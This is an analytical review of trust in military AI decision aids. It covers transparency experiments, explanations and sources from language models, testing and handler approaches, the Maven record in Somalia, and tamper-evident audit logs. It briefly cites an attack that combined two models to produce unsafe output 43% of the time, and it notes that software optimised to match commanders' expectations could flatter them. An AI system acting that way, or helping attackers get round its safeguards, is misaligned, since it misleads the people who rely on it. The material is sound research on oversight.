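Military researchers study this question under the name *agent transparency*. An agent here is software that recommends or takes actions, and it is transparent if its operator can see what it intends and why. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a three-level model of transparency in 2014. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, explains the model. Level 1 shows the agent's goal and proposed action, level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds the predicted outcome and how uncertain it is. For a convoy, level 1 might read "take the eastern road".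 Level 2 would add "fog on the western road", and level 3 would add "arrival 20 minutes later, or 40 if the fog spreads".

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested displays based on this model. Participants directed uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission an agent offered a preferred plan and an alternative. The preferred plan was wrong in three missions out of eight. Participants also received intelligence messages, some of which bore on the choice. These rates come from the figures in Bhaskara's review:

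| Display | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 45% | 31 points |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 33% | 54 points |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 19% | 70 points |

Participants chose between only two plans, so rejecting a wrong plan meant choosing the right one. They were therefore right in about 68%, 80% and 86% of missions, whereas always following the agent would have been right in 62.5%. The extra information did not increase their workload or slow them down.

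These are large gains, but the agent's supporting information was always accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong. In a real headquarters, software that misreads a photograph may give an officer both a wrong target and a wrong reason for striking it.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing provenance, because one of the displays it tested showed the age of the agent's information. Sixty participants guided a simulated convoy while watching for threats and answering messages. The agent recommended 18 route changes, 6 of which were wrong.

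| Display | Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 |
| Recommendation and reason, such as dense fog | 1.14 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of the information | 2.65 |

When the agent gave a reason, participants accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong recommendations and did not reject noticeably more of the right ones. Adding the age of the information undid most of this gain. Wright and colleagues suggest that the age made the situation more ambiguous, so people fell back on the agent's advice. The display might show that a report was four hours old, but not whether that was too old to rely on.

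Trust ratings were lowest in the group that performed best. An armed force that chose among these displays by surveying its users would probably have rejected the one that worked best. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which covers two studies, warns that showing uncertainty may also lower ratings of trust and usability, yet Mercado's participants rejected many more wrong plans when the display showed uncertainty.

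Wright and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 60 other participants. This time the map showed hazards on both the original and the alternative route, and the agent's reasons were longer. Giving reasons now had little effect on how many wrong recommendations people accepted, and adding the age seemed to make performance worse, as it had in the first experiment. A headquarters probably resembles this experiment more than the first, since its staff work with a crowded map.

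Later results are also mixed. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each chose vehicles for 200 missions, with advice from a program that was right 75% of the time. When the display also showed how the program had reached its advice and the outcomes it predicted, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload.

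Tatasciore and colleagues also describe less encouraging experiments. In two of their own, transparency helped people tell right advice from wrong, but also made them more inclined to agree with advice in general. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara et al., transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. In another, by Gegoff et al., it helped people reject wrong advice from a program they knew was less reliable, but did not eliminate their tendency to accept wrong advice from a highly reliable one. Seeing a system's reasons may therefore help officers least when they believe it rarely fails.

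Most of these participants were students. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports simulator experiments with licensed nuclear power crews, who seemed to benefit from seeing what individual controllers and protection systems were doing. The benefit did not clearly extend to automation that ran whole procedures, which more closely resembles a program that proposes a plan.

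### Confidence

Half of Tatasciore's students also saw a confidence rating for each piece of the program's advice, either "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The ratings had no overall effect on how well students used the advice. Students did pay attention to the ratings, but when confidence was lower, they rejected more of the right advice as well as more of the wrong advice.

Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw a continuously updated confidence display were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only the system's overall reliability. But pilots with the display commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

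A confidence label is useful if it separates the cases where the system is more accurate than the officer from those where it is less accurate. Suppose that half of a system's recommendations are labeled "high" and are right 90% of the time, while the rest are labeled "low" and are right 60% of the time. An officer who alone would be right 70% of the time in both groups should follow the "high" recommendations and decide the other cases without the system. That gives an accuracy of 80%, compared with 75% for following every recommendation.

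If the two rates were 78% and 72%, the officer would do best to follow both, and the label would not help the officer decide. A headquarters therefore needs to know both what the labels mean and how accurate its own officers are, but it may not have measured either.

### Explanations and sources from a language model

The most useful experiment on sources comes from civilian question answering. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional model answered each question and was right half the time. Participants saw its answer either alone or with a short explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

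| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Two of the gaps are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often looked more plausible than its right ones.

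Showing sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what the proposal needs. Explanations made them agree more with both. Participants rated the justification in Theta's explanations at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so they apparently could not tell good explanations from bad ones.

Kim and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which explanations increased reliance on wrong advice. They suggest that people often judge an explanation by how fluent or expert it sounds rather than examining it closely. Some may also assume that a system is trustworthy simply because it offers explanations.

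Reasons probably helped people guide a convoy because participants could check them against other information. For example, a reason such as "dense fog" can conflict with a message from command that the fog has cleared. When a language model explains a wrong answer, it usually selects details that support that answer, and a reader who knows nothing else about the subject cannot check them. Reasons should therefore be most useful to an officer with independent knowledge of the case.

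Contradictions within an explanation can also make people less likely to accept a wrong answer. The explanation for one of Theta's wrong answers put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Agreement with wrong answers was 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three explanations contained such contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so the difference may partly reflect the questions.

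The best display depends on how accurate the system is. With a model that is right half the time, people who saw only sources were right 52.6% of the time, compared with 51.5% for those who also saw an explanation. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 80% of the time, they would be right 65.1% of the time with sources alone and 68.5% with sources and an explanation. However, adding the explanation would also lead them to accept slightly more wrong answers, about 15 per 100 questions instead of 14. Kim and colleagues did not test a more accurate model, and people might check its answers less.

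Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one in each of the four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer in 37.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the sources but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and they spent about twice as long on each task. Perhaps more surprisingly, 63% of their answers were still wrong when Theta was wrong, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate.

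When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources also raised participants' average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. An officer who sees a list of sources may therefore feel more confident without reading any of them. If the sources are out of date, as at Minab, even an officer who reads them may become more confident in a false label.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

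Designers can also have officers record their own judgement before the recommendation appears. In the logic-puzzle experiments on time pressure, people who gave their own answer first tended to follow wrong advice less often. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept advice. According to the paper's title, these can reduce overreliance.

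An officer who has already decided that a vehicle is an ambulance will notice when the software labels it a fuel truck, but one who reads the label first may look at the same picture and see a fuel tank on the back.

People who have already committed to a decision may also resist good advice. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that deciding first cuts *r0* from 0.7 to 0.5 but also cuts *r1* from 0.9 to 0.8. The gap between the two widens from 20 to 30 points, yet accuracy falls from 80.4% to 79.6%. In every 100 cases, officers follow 4 fewer wrong recommendations and 8 fewer right ones. A commander might accept that trade for a planned target in a town, where a mistake could kill many people, but not when missiles are incoming.

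The method also requires a judgement that the officer can make alone. A trained officer can identify vehicles in a picture, but nobody can write an alternative plan for a brigade in ten minutes. For a plan, officers could instead list beforehand what would make it unacceptable, such as a route across a bridge that nobody has checked since a flood.

A more drastic option is to show the evidence without the recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in a simulated vehicle-management task in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Participants seemed to examine the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when they had one. They were also slower and less accurate overall without recommendations. Removing the advice prevents people from following it blindly, but they may then struggle to make sense of the evidence.

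### Provenance in front of analysts

Most of this evidence concerns reasons, confidence or web links. Very few published experiments have shown analysts provenance records, and none seems to have tested whether such records help commanders follow right recommendations and reject wrong ones.

The closest study tested a handoff between intelligence analysts. In *The Influence of Visual Provenance Representations on Strategies*, Block, Esmaeili and colleagues (2022) asked 36 students to take over an investigation into illegal arms dealers and the spread of a disease. The students had 30 minutes and 103 fictional documents, of which 16 were relevant. Every student received a partly correct note from the previous analyst. A third also saw which countries' documents that analyst had covered, and another third also saw a history of the analyst's searches and highlights.

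Block and colleagues found no meaningful differences in the written conclusions, but with only 12 people in each group and reports that varied widely, they could easily have missed one. Students who saw the history opened a median of 28.5 documents, compared with 41.5 for those who had only the note, and more of the documents they opened were ones the earlier analyst had already read.

If a headquarters wants an independent check, showing the reviewer the first analyst's trail is a risk, because the reviewer may confirm every step and still miss a report that contradicts the conclusion. It may be better to let the reviewer search first and open the trail afterwards.

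Other work with analysts measures opinions more than decisions. In *SmartBook* (2023), ten intelligence analysts and two decision-makers from Canadian government boards tried software that drafts situation reports. Three of the ten analysts felt no need to do further research before trusting its reports. That could be reasonable or careless, depending on how often the reports were wrong. In *Wires Crossed in A Digital World* (Osman, Rebensky and colleagues, 2023), two people explained how they chose among articles that software had recommended for an intelligence question. They considered the date, title, source and author, among other things. Their explanations are helpful to a designer but provide little evidence about whether such details lead to better choices.

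*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger experiment with members of the public. In it, 595 people in the United States and Britain saw a mock social media feed, first without provenance information and then with it. The information, which included who had made and edited an image or video, helped them doubt deceptive items, especially images assembled from several others. But when a provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some people also stopped believing images that were not deceptive, because they confused the quality of the record with the truth of the image.

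Commanders could make the same mistake if the proposal made trust in a report depend on a complete record. A gap in the record is a reason to seek confirmation, but it isn't evidence that the report is false.

The missing military experiment would be fairly easy to run. Two hundred staff officers could each judge 40 recommendations, 8 of them wrong, with provenance shown to only half the officers. Some errors should come from old observations, some from counting one source twice, and some from a mistaken report with a neat, complete record. Provenance would probably help officers catch the first two kinds. It might make them more likely to accept the third, and the experiment should measure by how much.

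### What to show first

Until someone runs that experiment, designers have to extrapolate from the ones above. Suppose software recommends striking a boatyard that it lists as a drone workshop. The first screen might read:

| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| Conflict | A business listing from May says that this building is a furniture shop |
| Age | Last seen 11 days ago; vehicles have moved in since |
| Missing | No record of who first identified it as a workshop |
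| Detail | Open the images, reports and full history |

The conflict comes first because it gives the officer something to check the recommendation against. It also has to be on the first screen because, if officers click as rarely as Kim's participants did, most will never see a contradiction in the third document behind a link.

Wright's results suggest that displays should not show age as a number alone. "Last seen 11 days ago" may leave officers as unsure as "time of report: 4 hours" seems to have left the participants. The display should also show whether anything has changed since, or whether the observation has passed the expected lifetime for that type of fact. This seems likely to work better, but it needs testing too.

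The line about missing sources should state what is missing without suggesting that the label is false. An officer who reads "No record of who first identified it" knows what to ask, whereas a red "unverified" stamp might lead the officer to dismiss a correct report. Sources withheld for secrecy need different wording, because the officer may be able to call someone who can see them.

Everything else, including the model's settings and the full edit history, can stay behind a link for reviewers who have time to read it.

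The first three lines should also stay blank when there is nothing to report, because officers soon learn to ignore a warning that is always there.

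## Trust based on testing, training and past performance

Mine-clearance teams walk down lanes where a dog has found nothing. Nobody can trace how the dog gets from a smell to a signal, but the team trusts it because it has watched the dog search hundreds of lanes where instructors had buried mines, and because the handler knows the dog gets careless in the heat. Commanders trust pilots, scouts and instruments for much the same reasons.

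On this view, a commander should decide whether to trust software in the same way, by asking how often it has been right, where it fails, and whether its operators know when to stop using it. Records of sources and steps would still help with repairs and inquiries, but trust would not depend on them.

### Handlers instead of users

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) gives perhaps the fullest version of this argument. Drawing on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, Wood divides trust into judgements about whether something is capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. An opaque system can prove capable and reliable in tests, and people might even call it ethical if it always holds back when civilians are near. We also trust other people, though their minds are opaque to us. Dog owners often trust their dogs more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows more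 about why dogs behave as they do. Wood concludes that trust depends mainly on familiarity.

Wood therefore proposes that soldiers act as handlers of AI systems, not just users. Handlers would join while engineers are still training the model, see its data and its mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field they would decide whether it was safe and lawful to let the system run, and be accountable for the result. Afterwards they would help technicians find faults and have some say in retraining.

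Suppose a brigade has software that marks mines in drone images and recommends lanes through a minefield. Under Wood's approach, the engineers who will rely on it would first spend weeks burying mines under wet leaves and beside scrap metal to see what it misses. This testing seems the most useful part of the proposal, because it shows the engineers failures they might otherwise discover only after someone was hurt.

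Wood acknowledges that the analogy with dogs has limits. A dog's mistake affects one team, but networked software can repeat a mistake across many vehicles at once. Software also fails for different reasons, such as jamming or poisoned training data, so handlers have to learn different warning signs. Soldiers can also become too attached to their machines, and one ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

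This kind of trust is also harder to build in a large headquarters. Maven has more than 100,000 users, and most cannot take part in training its models. Those models also changed during 2026, and an officer may not notice a new model behind the same screen as easily as a handler would notice a different dog. Wood wants handlers to use their "gut feelings" as a quick check in combat, but people need feedback to make such feelings reliable. A dog's handler gets feedback when the instructor digs up the mine, but officers who approve targets often get none.

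Wood offers a philosophical argument and a sketch of how to apply it, but no experiment. Wood also accepts that auditable processes could help a handler who already knows the system well.

### Plans that nobody can explain

Hill and Blair (2025) argue in *Alien Oracles* that a commander who insists on understanding every recommendation may also lose the best ones. They give an example from the American Civil War. In 1863 General Ulysses Grant left his supply lines and marched his army between two enemy forces to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman expected a disaster but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell.

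Hill and Blair expect AI to propose plans that look reckless to experienced officers. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake but that helped it win. A program can find such moves by exploring far more possibilities than a person could, without relying on the principles people use. The more original its plan, the harder it may be for officers to see why it should work. The program's explanation may not help them, because it may not reflect how the program found the plan.

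But AlphaGo's developers could check its moves by playing more games, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. A simulated war follows whatever rules its designers chose, so a strange plan that wins there may only exploit an error in the simulator. Vicksburg is also a selective example, because people remember reckless plans that worked. Pfaff notes that Grant may just have been gambling under political pressure.

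Hill and Blair propose checking AI recommendations with a rule borrowed from artillery, where a crew fires only if two independent calculations of the firing data match. Several independently developed AI systems would work on the same problem. A commander would see the recommendations they agreed on, and if the systems disagreed, a person would find out why.

Agreement between systems means little if they share their mistakes, as with reports that share a source. If three models are each wrong in 10% of cases, and half of each model's errors come from the same out-of-date database, all three are wrong together in about 5% of cases, compared with 0.1% if their errors were unrelated. The rule may also filter out the brilliant plans that Hill and Blair want to save. If only one model in five finds such a plan, the models disagree and the plan goes to an officer who, by Hill and Blair's own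 account, probably can't understand it.

### Pfaff's measures of fit

Pfaff looks for a way to judge machine output that requires neither a full explanation nor a long record of success. The monograph borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle because it has a right answer that more data can help find, while the enemy's intent is a mystery that more data may not settle.

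For puzzles, Pfaff accepts the usual evidence of reliability: technical checks of the model, its performance in varied conditions, its record of successes and failures, and expert judgement of its assumptions. For mysteries, past success is a weak guide because the next situation may be new. Pfaff would therefore assess how well the people, software and data together fit the environment in which they operate.

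| Measure | What it assesses | Examples of metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Representational fit | Whether the picture shows what matters in a usable form | Accuracy, anomalies found and missed, how clearly it shows uncertainty, how much radio traffic it needs |
| Inferential fit | Whether its hypotheses are good enough to act on | How well a hypothesis explains the evidence compared with its rivals, and whether it is consistent with what staff already know |
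| Output and adaptability fit | Whether it leads to good decisions and improves with feedback | Quality of decisions, response to new information, ability to propose alternatives |

Staff would score the software on the metrics in each planning cycle and watch the trend. Suppose the software explains why the enemy mined one road and left another open, but its explanation fits the reports less well each week. The software's score for inferential fit would fall, and staff would have reason to doubt its next explanation even if no single prediction had clearly failed.

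Some of these metrics are easy to use now, such as the share of anomalies that the software misses. The inferential metrics depend largely on the staff's opinions. Pfaff also wants systems to have "cognitive resonance", meaning how closely their recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. Grant's plan would have scored badly on this measure with Sherman, and a supplier who optimised for it could end up with software that flatters commanders.

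Pfaff gives no passing scores or trial results, and accepts that nobody can fully assess a decision until after acting on it. The measures could help a headquarters notice over several months that a system is getting worse, but they are less useful to a commander who has to decide tonight whether a plan is sound.

### What 300 clean trials establish

Finding mines is closer to a puzzle, so testing can provide much better evidence. Suppose the engineers try the software on 300 lanes and it never misses a mine. If its true failure rate is *p* per lane, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

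(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. Software that failed on 1% of lanes would get through all 300 only about one time in twenty, so the engineers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower, but they can't conclude that it is zero. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and they would need about 475 trials with only that one failure to bring it back to 1%.

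A 1% bound on the error rate may not be good enough, because it would allow up to 130 mistakes across the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without an error to support a rate below one in 10,000.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 30 of the 300 lanes were wet, the bound for wet lanes is about 10%. The trials have to be independent as well. If the 300 lanes lie in only ten fields, and soil type determines whether the software can detect the mines, the test is closer to ten trials than 300, and the bound for ten clean trials is 26%.

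### When the enemy, the data or the model changes

The calculation assumes that future lanes will resemble those in the test, but an enemy has good reason to make them different. If the enemy switches from metal to plastic mines, the 300 trials set no limit on how many of them the software will miss.

The data can also change by themselves. Pfaff describes an image classifier that seemed good at distinguishing huskies from wolves but had learned to look for snow in the background. It would have kept passing tests until the photographs came from a different season. Even a small change can matter. If the software fails on 1% of familiar lanes but on half of a new kind that makes up 5% of the total, its overall failure rate rises from 1% to 3.45% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50%).

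A change to the model can also make test results obsolete, and software agents can change without an update. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options, and promised "rigorous testing". Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices to see how much confidence such testing can justify. They found that established methods rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken. For example, testers assume that repeated trials are independent and that results remain valid until someone declares a change to the system.

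An agent with a memory can violate both. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of ships at sea from one watch to the next. It stores guesses alongside real sightings without marking which is which, and the next officer inherits the mixed record. Nobody retests the agent because its software version hasn't changed since the test.

Richard and colleagues conclude that current evidence can't support a broad claim that such a system is reliable in command and control. They propose ten narrower claims instead, which fall into three groups:

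| Aim | What testers would try to establish |
|---|---|
| Define the job | The agent keeps to a stated role and setting. Testers can recognise a bad series of steps even when the final answer looks right. Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect. |
| Keep track of changes | Testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from normal variation and find its cause. Corrections reach everything that depends on the faulty information in time. |
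| Test agents together | Results for single agents still hold when they work together, or testers can measure the difference. Testers can observe messages between agents, trace errors to their origin, and detect new abilities or goals. |

One way to detect change is to keep a frozen copy of the system that passed the tests and give it a sample of the fielded system's inputs. If their answers start to differ, the fielded system's memory has probably changed its behaviour. The claims about agents working together matter because agents that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models that each complied with fewer than 3% of malicious requests produced unsafe output 43% of the time when an attacker combined them.

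Evidence would also have an expiry condition and a named person responsible for it. Approval of the mine software might lapse when snow falls, when the enemy lays a new type of mine or when the supplier changes the model. Expiry conditions address the main weakness of a one-off test, but someone still has to notice the new mines. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that many of the methods are immature, and they leave the question of how well people can supervise such agents for later.

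### Training people to know the limits

CSET gives commanders similar but more practical advice. They should first check the system's scope, meaning the uses and settings it suits. Software can predict a shell's flight from physical laws, but there is no comparable model of what an enemy commander will do. They should then ask whether the data support the system's conclusions, since data on real wars are scarce and often skewed by deception or by where the sensors were. They also need to know how people and organisations behave with the system, for example whether its ease of use leads a staff to make hasty decisions.

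CSET recommends that commanders decide when and where their staff may use a system. Operators involved in lethal operations should pass an exam for their role, and units should recertify regularly and share performance figures with testers. Each unit should also have an officer who records AI failures and user mistakes, much as the services already record accidents.

Practice with a good system may not teach operators its limits. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, an officer who handles 20 recommendations in an exercise has only an 18% chance of seeing an error. The officer would need to handle about 300 for a 95% chance. Most officers would therefore see only correct recommendations during the exercise, which could encourage automation bias.

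Trainers can plant errors in the recommendations, as Wood's handlers would do for themselves. They should choose the kinds of error that testers have found, which the US Army failed to do for its Patriot crews. They should also tell operators how often errors occur in real use. Otherwise, someone who has just seen 10 planted errors in 40 recommendations may reject too much good advice.

### One recommendation and the average

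Even a well-tested system with well-trained operators fails at some average rate, and the commander has to decide about a single case. Suppose the mine software misses mines in 1% of lanes overall, but 2% of its recommendations rely on images more than a day old, and the enemy lays new mines at night. If the software misses mines in 30% of the lanes with old images, it misses them in about 0.4% of the rest (0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.4% ≈ 1%).

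An officer who knows only the average will treat every lane as a 1% risk. If the officer can also see the date of the image, they will send a new drone over the lanes with a 30% risk and use the others with more confidence. An enemy could also feed the software an old image with a false date, and if no test included such a forgery, the test results give no indication of the danger. A provenance record might expose the forgery if it showed that the image did not come from any of the brigade's drones.

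But the officer could not have known from the date alone that the risk was 30%. To calculate that figure, someone had to compare past recommendations with what was in the ground.

A perfect trace can also lead back to a method that doesn't work. For example, a program might look for enemy headquarters by counting phone calls from each building. Even if the log is accurate, the calculation is correct and an auditor can follow each step, the program may keep choosing hospitals, because hospitals make many calls too. To discover this, someone has to check what the buildings it chose earlier turned out to be.

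### The field record in Somalia

Test ranges can't reproduce a real war, so the record of a system in the field should be valuable evidence. For Maven, the most direct attempt to examine it is a study of Somalia by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, compares US strikes in the two years before and after Maven's image-recognition models arrived there in December 2017. The date comes from Katrina Manson's book on the programme. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures:

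| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The actual rate was 0.52, which accounts for the other 19 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, a difference small enough to be chance.

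Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet a standard of near certainty. That change alone could explain both the extra strikes and the higher death rate. The study also compares periods rather than strikes with and without Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi's version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), has an accurate headline, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI caused the rise. The study's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is sound, but it doesn't rule out that Maven prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more.

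Shabibi also describes a single strike in which Maven's role is clearer. In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men. A third, who gave his name as Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

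If Barakat's account is true, this would still have counted as a success in a test of the detector, because there was a vehicle. The mistake was judging it to be a threat. A low error rate for detecting objects therefore doesn't show how often the resulting strikes are justified.

Any field record also depends on someone finding out what each strike did. In April 2018, US Africa Command announced that a strike near El Buur, Somalia, had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, but a year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). According to The Intercept (2020), the command's internal documents for the first half of 2019 listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, but the command acknowledged no civilian casualties for the whole year.

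A targeting system's apparent error rate can depend heavily on which record of civilian deaths is used. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only incidents that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars judged the local reporting to be fair. US forces had confirmed 5 deaths. A commander who judged a targeting system by the Airwars figures could therefore count at least 18 times as many civilian deaths as a commander who used the official count. Airwars relies on local reports and can't inspect classified footage, so some of its cases may be wrong.

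Official casualty figures can also arrive too late to be much use. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report that accepted the deaths, from strikes in Yemen in 2025, more than seven months after that year ended. If a targeting model had contributed to such an error, staff could have used the model for thousands of other targets before the correction reached them.

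A force that wants to base trust on past performance needs a record of which system contributed to each strike and what the strike hit. The Pentagon seems to have made this harder. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database.

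## Who can inspect the records, and what the rules require

The armed force that makes a targeting mistake usually owns the records of it. An outside investigator needs permission to read those records and needs to know that they are complete and unchanged since the strike.

### What makes a log usable later

An investigator can test whether a log is complete by comparing it with a count that other people keep for their own reasons. If an ammunition store issued 100 missiles, crews returned 3 and the strike log accounts for 95, then two launches are missing from the log. Nobody keeps a separate count of warnings or doubts, so it is much harder to find out whether any are missing.

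Records also have to be kept long enough for mistakes to come to light. The analyst's note about the school in Minab was more than six years old on the day of the strike, so a rule that deleted such notes after five years would have destroyed it before the strike. A force could keep text for decades at little cost. It can't keep all its footage, but it could save the footage used for each target it strikes and stop all deletion as soon as someone alleges civilian harm.

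Logs from different systems need a common clock. Suppose a commander approves a strike at 10:00:00, and 40 seconds later an analyst relabels the building as a clinic. If the map server's clock is 90 seconds slow, it stamps the new label 09:59:10. An investigator would wrongly conclude that the commander ignored a warning that had been on the screen for 50 seconds. Many military systems get their time from GPS satellites, whose signals enemies jam, so each system should regularly log how far its clock is from a reference clock.

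Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* counts three missile impacts on the school compound in Minab and raises the legal question of whether anyone reassessed the target after the first. To find out, an investigator would have to compare the launch times with the times when any pictures of the damage reached headquarters.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

A *digest* is a short value computed from a piece of data, and changing the data almost always changes the digest. In a *hash chain*, the program computes each log entry's digest from the entry and the previous digest, so changing one entry almost always changes its digest and every later one.

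In a toy version, the log for a strike on a radio mast contains three numbers: the people expected nearby (40), the weight of the bomb in kilograms (250) and the time of approval (14:20, written as 1420). The program starts from zero. To get each digest, it multiplies the previous digest by 31, adds the new number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The first digest is 40. For the second, 31 × 40 + 250 = 1,490, which leaves 493.

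| Entry | Original | Digest | Altered | New digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People nearby | 40 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Bomb weight | 250 | 493 | 250 | 374 |
| Approval time | 1420 | 751 | 1420 | 53 |

After the strike, an officer changes 40 to 4 in the log. If the officer leaves the old digests in place, anyone who repeats the calculation will find that the first digest doesn't match. If the officer recalculates all three digests, the log is consistent again, but it ends in 53 instead of 751. Only someone who wrote down 751 before the change can detect this.

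A hash chain protects a log only if someone outside the force's control regularly receives the latest digest. If an inspector gets it every hour, a forger has at most an hour to rewrite an entry undetected. The inspector can also use the digest to detect whether the force has deleted the last few entries or kept two versions of the log to show to different people.

The toy method has only 997 possible digests, so a forger could soon find other numbers that also produce 751. The widely used SHA-256 method has about 10⁷⁷, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two texts with the same digest.

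The chain proves that nobody has silently changed the log since the inspector received the digest. It can't show whether 40 was a fair estimate of the number of people nearby or a figure the analyst made up, and it can't reveal a warning that someone gave by phone and nobody entered. When staff discover an honest mistake, they should add a correction as a new entry and leave the old one, because the investigator needs to know what people believed at the time.

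### US policy on traceability

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and reaffirmed them in a 2021 memorandum. The principle closest to the proposal examined here is "Traceable". As worded in the memorandum, it calls for "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". This covers how engineers build a system and how staff operate it. It does not clearly require a log of each recommendation, and the auditors seem to be the department's own people.

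It is uncertain how much force the principles still have. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the defence department, issued a new AI strategy. Its section on responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" (Defense One, 2026). According to R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, the strategy requires the department's AI office to align all existing AI guidance with it. The department does not seem to have publicly withdrawn the principles, but the AI office may now interpret them narrowly.

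*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) explains that the strategy also set up a board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they come from a statute. An audit requirement that exists only in department policy may therefore be easy to set aside. The strategy requires the department to adopt the newest AI models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to work out what to log.

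The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, to a degree that fits the consequences of an unintended attack. But the directive covers weapon systems, so it probably doesn't apply to software that only recommends targets to a person. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring it under the directive.

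In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive updated within 90 days, by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July, and no new version seems to have been made public by early December.

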